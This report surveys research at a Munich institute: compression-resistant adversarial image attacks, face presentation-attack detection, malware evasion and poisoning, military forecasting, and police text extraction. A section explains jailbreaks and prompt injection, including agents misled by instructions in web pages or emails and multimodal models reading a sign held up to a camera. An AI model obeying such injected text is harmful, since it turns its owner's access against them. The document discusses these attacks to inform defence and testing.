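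Images on the web usually go through JPEG compression, which researchers once hoped would remove an attacker's changes. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks and measures how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear in each one. It then rounds these values to multiples of a step size. With a step of 10, a value of 23 becomes 20. If an attacker has changed the 23 to 24, it still becomes 20, so the change is lost. Rounding also makes attacks harder to compute. Attackers usually use the slope of the detector's output to decide which way to change each pixel, but a rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

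According to *Human Aligned Compression*, early research found JPEG to be a workable defence, but later work showed that it protects only against attackers who don't take the compression into account.

Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, looked for an attack that survives compression and remains hard to see. Their starting point was a well-known method that seeks the smallest change that will fool the target. They replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, and added a search for the compression setting to prepare for. One of their experiments separates the effects of the two additions. The attacker has full access to the target model, and a higher quality setting means gentler compression:

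| Attack | Success at quality 70 | Success at quality 80 | Success at quality 90 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 0.067 |
| With JPEG approximation | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% | 0.068 |
| With approximation and search | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% | 0.121 |

JPEG compression stops most of the standard attacks. The approximation alone helps a lot at quality 80, but the attack fails again at quality 90, where compression removes less. It seems to have adapted to one way of rounding, so an attacker using it would have to know how a website compresses its images. The search removes this dependence, and the success rate stays at around 65 per cent across all three settings. But the average distortion is almost 80 per cent greater, so part of the improvement comes from altering the images more. However, the paper reports more success than rival methods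 for the same amount of distortion in all of its experiments.

A third of the attacks still failed, and other formats might protect better. The researchers leave JPEG 2000, which uses a different mathematical description of the image, to future work. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that newer, learned compression methods offer meaningful protection, even when the attacker adapts to them, if they rebuild a realistic, detailed picture. Attackers could break the other learned methods. For ordinary JPEG, a detector's score on compressed images should not count as evidence of its security unless the attacker in the test knew about the compression.

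### Masks in front of a camera

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake face, such as a photograph or a mask, and can't adjust single pixels because the camera, lighting and angle all affect the image. Detection modules first relied on hand-designed measures of skin texture, and later on neural networks trained on real and fake faces. A trained module may miss a kind of mask that wasn't in its training examples. Kus and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors for industrial networks.

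Gomez-Barrero's group has also tested general models that process both images and text, including Gemma, Qwen and Pixtral, on four standard databases of facial presentation attacks. The researchers did not train the models for the task. They asked for a judgement using several combinations of written instructions, and focused on how the models performed with few or no examples. The error rate was below 5 per cent on the first database and up to 23 per cent on the others. The institute reports that some attacks were harder to detect than others, but does not say which. The group plans to train the models for the task next.

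It calls these results very promising. They look less so beside *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested nine models from four families, also without training for the task. The average error rate was between 35 and 50 per cent. This rate is the mean of two shares,

½ (attacks accepted as real + real faces rejected as attacks),

so tossing a coin would give 50 per cent.

The difference in method may explain part of the gap. The 2026 experiment used a single fixed instruction and compressed versions of the models, whereas the Munich group tried several instructions and may have supplied examples. The databases may also differ in difficulty. If the group chose the best instruction using the same images on which it measured the error, its error figures would be too low. A fair test would choose the instruction on one database and measure the error on another. This would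 also be closer to real use, since nobody at a border gate knows in advance which mask will be used.

At an airport with 10,000 honest travellers a day, rejecting even 5 per cent of real faces would cause 500 false alarms a day, and rejecting 23 per cent would cause 2,300. General models are also large and slow for a task that has to finish while someone waits at a gate. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* found that CLIP ViT-B/32, a fairly small image model, offered the best balance of accuracy and computing effort among the models it compared. For now, the general models seem more useful as a second opinion on unusual cases than as a replacement for trained modules.

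### Should researchers publish attacks?

Research of this kind gives attackers ideas and sometimes finished tools. The code released with the JPEG study, for example, makes alterations that survive uploading, which is what people who spread fake pictures need. Anyone can download the attack the day it is released, but a website may not update its detector for years.

The usual reply is that defenders can't test a detector without attacks, and criminals will look for weaknesses anyway. McFadden and colleagues provide good evidence for the first point. When they trained detectors against an older, weaker attack, REPLICANT still succeeded in 62.4 per cent of cases, compared with 9.9 per cent when they trained them against REPLICANT itself. Defenders who know only weak attacks will therefore overestimate their security.

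Testing can also uncover problems in products that millions of people use. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that Gmail's malware detection relied partly on a single neural network, and that changing a few bytes could mislead this network. The paper urges researchers to examine real systems more often. The company that runs such a system can fix a weakness for all its users, ideally before the details are published.

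The evidence on how much published malware tools help criminals is mixed. Košťál and Jureček describe one learning system that evaded the detector it had trained on in 53.84 per cent of cases, but commercial antivirus products in only 2.31 per cent. Random changes evaded the commercial products more often, in 11.65 per cent of cases. Another system, MalwareTotal, reportedly evaded two commercial products more than 92 per cent of the time. Its developers have not put the code online, but give it to researchers on request.

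Košťál and Jureček chose full publication and released almost 78,000 altered malicious programs for training and testing. Their experiments also show how someone could misuse such a collection. When altered programs with false labels made up 0.5 per cent of a detector's training data, the evasion rate rose from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent.

The reply therefore justifies publishing what was attacked, how often it failed and which defence helped. It is a weaker justification for putting a ready-made tool online for everyone, since defenders can get one on request. MalwareTotal's arrangement seems a reasonable compromise for attacks on systems that nobody can fix quickly, but outsiders find it harder to check the results, and a small company or a student may not get access.

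### How attacks on language models differ

A malware or image detector has one narrow task, and an attack succeeds when the detector gives the wrong label. Researchers can count such errors and train against them. Language models produce text of any kind, so they can go wrong in many more ways. A "jailbreak" is a request worded to make a model help with something its developers wanted it to refuse. In a "prompt injection", an attacker places instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that was only meant to summarise the text follows them.

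Neither attack has to resemble a harmless original, so a limit on the size of the change, like the ε used for images, has little meaning. The consequences can also be more serious when the model controls an AI agent, which can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. A deceived agent may use the access its owner gave it to do the damage itself, rather than just letting something through as a detector would. Besides training the model to resist, defenders can require a person to approve important steps or restrict the agent's permissions, which have no equivalent in a malware detector.

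The face recognition experiments involve both fields. A model that takes written instructions and can read text in pictures might respond to words on a sign held up to the camera. Older detection modules can't read, so they don't have this weakness. Anyone who wants to use general models at a border gate should test for it.

CODE has mostly used language models as tools, for example to classify texts for the police. No project title in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 mentions jailbreaks, prompt injection or attacks on AI agents, though individual papers may cover these subjects. Ntoutsi's group studies both generative AI and resistance to manipulation, so it would be well placed to research them.

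## AI for military and police decisions

In most of CODE's work for the armed forces and the police, software produces a forecast, recommendation or summary, and a person decides what to do with it. The applications range from ordering spare parts to reading police reports, and that person can notice mistakes much more easily in some than in others.

### Spare parts for the Boxer

The GTK Boxer is a wheeled armoured vehicle used by the German army. Moll's team is developing software that forecasts which spare parts the Boxer will need, so that fewer vehicles stand idle in workshops. According to the Research Institute CODE, the project treats planned replacements and unplanned damage separately.

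Planned replacements follow fixed intervals, so their timing is largely known. The software has to work out which parts belong together in one package and when each package should arrive. Unplanned damage is harder to predict, so the team uses a learning model that estimates the probability of future defects from usage profiles, including how far a vehicle has driven, over what terrain and under what load.

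A probability is more useful here than a single predicted number. Suppose a unit has 40 vehicles, and each has a 5 per cent chance of needing a new gearbox in a given month. The unit will need two gearboxes on average, but a stock of two is enough in only 68 per cent of months. Three are enough in 86 per cent and four in 95 per cent. The standard rule in operations research is to stock the smallest number k for which

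P(demand ≤ k) ≥ c / (c + h),

where c is the cost of lacking a part and h the cost of storing one that nobody needs. If a missing gearbox costs nine times as much as a surplus one, the right-hand side is 0.9 and the unit should keep four.

Such a forecast is hard to test because most parts are rarely needed. If a workshop needs a certain part in 3 weeks out of 52, a program that always predicts zero has an average error of 0.058 parts a week. A program that correctly predicts the long-run average has an error of 0.109, almost twice as much, although only the second program is useful for planning. Arnold, Moll and Pickl have published a conference paper on choosing error measures for series that consist mostly of zeros.

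The team's first obstacle was inconsistent part names in the records, because staff had described parts in their own words. The researchers have to clean these up before they can merge the stock data with usage and sensor data. Even clean records show only which parts workshops used, which may differ from what they needed if a part was out of stock. And if most of the driving took place in training, the model will have little data on combat damage.

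The project is one of the first of its kind to use pCloudBw, the Bundeswehr's own cloud, and adds functions to a larger military programme for forecasting equipment needs. A web interface is meant to show key figures to the people who plan procurement, maintenance and deployments. CODE's report for 2025 describes their access through the cloud as a future step and gives no figures on the forecasts' accuracy. Once the system is running, planners can easily check the accuracy by comparing each month's forecast with the parts that workshops requested.

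### Reinforcement learning for NATO

Moll has also taken part in SAS-181, a NATO research group on reinforcement learning for "decision advantage", the military term for deciding better and faster than an opponent. The group ran from February 2023 to May 2026, with members from governments, armed forces and universities. According to CODE, its tasks were to survey existing work, develop a framework for decision support based on reinforcement learning, derive good practice and recommend further research. They did not include building a system for use in the field. Moll is involved in a second NATO group, on military uses of quantum computing, which runs until April 2027 and also aims to speed up decisions.

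SAS-181 covers approximate dynamic programming as well as reinforcement learning. Dynamic programming is an older method for planning a series of decisions. It assigns each state s a value V(s), the total reward that a planner can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over a of the average of [ r + γ V(s′) ].

Here a is an action, s′ is the state that follows, and r and γ are again the reward and the discount. Once the values are known, the best action is the one with the highest result. But there are usually far too many states to list every value. Twenty depots that each hold between zero and nine units of one item have 10²⁰ possible combinations. Approximate dynamic programming therefore replaces the full list of values with a formula or a neural network that estimates them, and reinforcement learning does much the same using simulated experience.

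The simulation is a weak point in military applications. An agent that plans supply routes might learn that side roads are safe because the simulated enemy attacks only main roads. A real enemy would notice the convoys on the side roads and attack them there. Training against many different simulated opponents can help, but as with the hardened malware detectors, an agent that succeeds against familiar opponents may still fail against new ones. There is also less feedback than in the Boxer project, because after a failed operation it is hard to tell whether the recommendation was bad or the enemy was lucky, and nobody can rerun the operation to find out.

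### Can people understand the recommendations?

A commander who can't check a recommendation against results needs another way to judge it. Explainable reinforcement learning is meant to show why an agent chose an action. Research on it has expanded quickly. An early review by Wells and Bednarz covered 25 studies, while *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers more than 250 papers. The two used different selection criteria, so the counts indicate growth only roughly.

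*A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) reviews research from 2017 to 2025 from the perspective of the people who receive the explanations. It extends the RCC framework (reasons, confidence and counterfactuals), originally meant for models that learn from labelled examples, to reinforcement learning. If software recommended ordering five gearboxes, for example, a reason might be that an exercise on rough ground starts next month. Confidence is how sure the software is that five gearboxes are better than four. A counterfactual describes what would change the recommendation, such as the number falling to two if the army cancelled the exercise.

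The review found two main approaches. In the "constructive" approach, the system produces an explicit explanation, such as a sentence about the exercise. In the "supportive" approach, it provides visual or textual cues, such as a map that highlights the rough ground, and users have to work out the reasoning themselves. These cues are easier to misunderstand than an explicit explanation, since two officers may draw different conclusions from the same map.

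The most important finding, from Moll and Dorsch, is that studies rarely measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. Wells and Bednarz had already criticised a lack of user studies. A clear explanation can make people more willing to follow a recommendation whether it is right or wrong, so asking users if they found the explanation helpful is not enough. A better experiment would deliberately include some wrong recommendations and compare how often people accept them with and without an explanation.

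### Extracting facts from police reports

CODE's work for the police deals with text. The institute says it has cooperated with the Bavarian State Criminal Police Office since 2015, and that under an agreement signed in September 2024 the office and the university jointly identify the research the police need. Geierhos's team took part in VIKING, a joint project on trustworthy AI for the police. A main result was a system that turns police reports into structured information.

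*Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis* (Maoro and Geierhos, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind. "Contestable" means that people can understand, question and correct the system's output. The researchers collected 405,560 reports from a website where German police forces publish press releases, and annotators labelled about 750 of them by hand for training and testing. The reports contain no names and, unlike internal files, mostly describe closed incidents.

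The software processes a report in stages. A first language model assigns one or more of four crime types: drugs, weapons, danger to life and limb, and other. A second model marks expressions that refer to people, places, organisations, objects, quantities and properties, while a rule-based program finds times and dates. A third model looks at pairs of marked expressions and decides whether and how they are related, for example whether "the man" was at "the entrance". With s expressions there are up to

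s(s − 1) / 2

pairs, so a report with 40 of them has 780. The software skips combinations that make no sense, but a single report can still require thousands of predictions across all stages.

How well this works depends on the question, as the precision (how many findings are right) and recall (how many real cases the model finds) show:

| What the model looks for | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
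| Drug offences | 99% | 98% |
| Danger to life and limb | 89% | 73% |
| Other crimes | 82% | 55% |
| A quantity and what it counts | 97% | 97% |
| Two expressions for the same person or thing | 81% | 89% |
| Who was where, or when | 56% | 54% |

The last row is the most worrying, because investigators often need to know who was where. Almost half of the links the model proposes in this category are wrong, and it misses almost half of the real ones. The overall F1 score for relationships is still 0.96, because most pairs have no relationship and the model is very good at recognising those. If each type of relationship counts equally, the score falls to 0.77.

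The whole process may do worse than the table suggests. The second model finds the beginning of 91 per cent of references to people and 76 per cent of places. If the third model's score comes from expressions that humans had marked, as seems likely, and the errors are independent, the software would find a person's link to a place in about

0.91 × 0.76 × 0.54 ≈ 37 per cent

of cases. The researchers also chose the best models on the same data they used for these scores, which tends to make results look slightly too good.

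### How an analyst can correct the software

The prototype runs in a web browser. An analyst sees the predicted crime types, each with a confidence score, and the text with the marked expressions in colour. Clicking on an expression opens its details, such as a map for a place. A diagram shows the relationships as arrows and can merge several expressions for the same person, such as "the man" and "the criminal", into one point.

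The analyst can change a crime type, delete or add an expression, and draw or remove an arrow. Because the third model depends on the second, the analyst should correct the expressions first, then ask for new relationships and check those. This prevents many of the accumulated errors in the calculation above. The software keeps earlier versions and logs both predictions and corrections, so a police force could later see which kinds of mistake are common.

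The prototype does not explain individual predictions, although VIKING as a whole did produce such explanations, along with methods for measuring and reducing bias. Maoro and Geierhos decided against showing which words influenced each prediction because this would take a lot of computing power and could overwhelm users. They consider confidence scores and good visualisation sufficient. Leaving the explanations out is reasonable when the analyst can read the original sentence next to the prediction. Confidence scores are a weaker substitute, because a score of 0.9 helps only if the model is right about nine times out of ten when it gives that score, and the published evaluation doesn't test this.

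The evaluation covers the language models but not the people using them. Only the researchers were involved in the design, no investigators tried the prototype, and it is not meant for real investigations. The prototype therefore shows that software with these correction functions can be built. It is not yet known whether investigators would use the functions or catch the important mistakes.

A suspect has no way to challenge the software directly. Maoro and Geierhos argue that this is acceptable because the system only marks information in a text, and investigators remain responsible for any accusation. That is true in court, but a wrong link between a person and a place can lead to questioning or a search long before a trial, and the person may never learn where the suspicion came from. Outside experts can't easily look for such errors because the training data are not public.

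### Does a human in the loop help?

Pickl led a workshop on AI and leadership at CODE's annual conference in 2025, together with Moll and the Swiss security researcher Bernhard Hämmerli. It dealt with management in general, so its conclusions apply to companies as well as military headquarters. Participants mainly called for organisations to define roles, approval steps and liability so that people stay "in the loop", particularly for decisions that affect security. They also warned of "shadow AI", which usually means staff using AI tools without their employer's knowledge. They proposed a laboratory for testing how people and AI systems work together.

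Clear responsibilities are useful, since otherwise everyone can assume that someone else has checked. They don't ensure that the check is any good. A person under time pressure may simply approve what the machine proposes, especially if it has been right many times before. Suppose a share p of recommendations is wrong. The reviewer lets through a share a of the wrong ones and rejects a share b of the right ones. In the best case, rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, while rejecting a right one leads to a mistake. The share of wrong decisions after the review is then

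p · a + (1 − p) · b.

If 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the error rate without a reviewer is 5 per cent. A hurried reviewer who lets 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations through lowers that rate only by rejecting fewer than about 1 per cent of the right ones. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the error rate unchanged but changes who is to blame for the errors.

CODE's own research gives reasons to take this objection seriously. Maoro and Geierhos cite a warning by the legal scholar Marco Almada that people who merely confirm or correct a machine's output may decide badly and lose some of their independence. Yet analysts using their prototype do just that, correcting predictions it has already filled in. Almada suggests offering several options and making the person choose one. That would be impractical for thousands of predictions, but feasible for the few on which an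 investigation depends. Moll and Dorsch found in 2025 that studies of explainable reinforcement learning rarely measure the quality of decisions, so it is unclear whether adding explanations would solve the problem.

Maoro and Geierhos suggest using the extracted information to filter whole collections of documents, for instance by crime type or place. But at a recall of 73 per cent, a filter for danger to life and limb would miss 270 out of 1,000 relevant reports. Analysts could not correct these omissions because they would not see the missing reports. A police force could estimate how many relevant reports the filter misses by having someone read a random sample of those it leaves out.

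The laboratory proposed at the workshop could test all this with officers and investigators. Participants also wanted measurable indicators of trust, but high trust is only good if it is warranted. It would be more informative to measure the shares a and b, both with plenty of time and under pressure. If a rises sharply under pressure, the sensible response is to give the reviewer more time or keep the software out of urgent decisions.

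### Autonomous weapons

The question of human control is most serious for weapons that select and attack targets themselves. CODE does not appear to have published research on such weapons. Its 2025 report lists no projects or publications on the subject for Moll, Pickl, Ntoutsi or Gomez-Barrero, and the drone work it describes is about protecting drones' software and radio links from attack. Ntoutsi did speak on a panel about AI in conflict and the protection of civilians at a side event of the 2025 Munich Security Conference.

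Governments have discussed such weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for years without concluding a treaty, and they disagree about whether international rules should be legally binding. If future rules require a person to approve an attack, the drafters will face the same problem as the workshop in Munich and will need to specify how much time and information that person must have, because a commander with a few seconds to approve a target may have little more control than one who is not asked at all.
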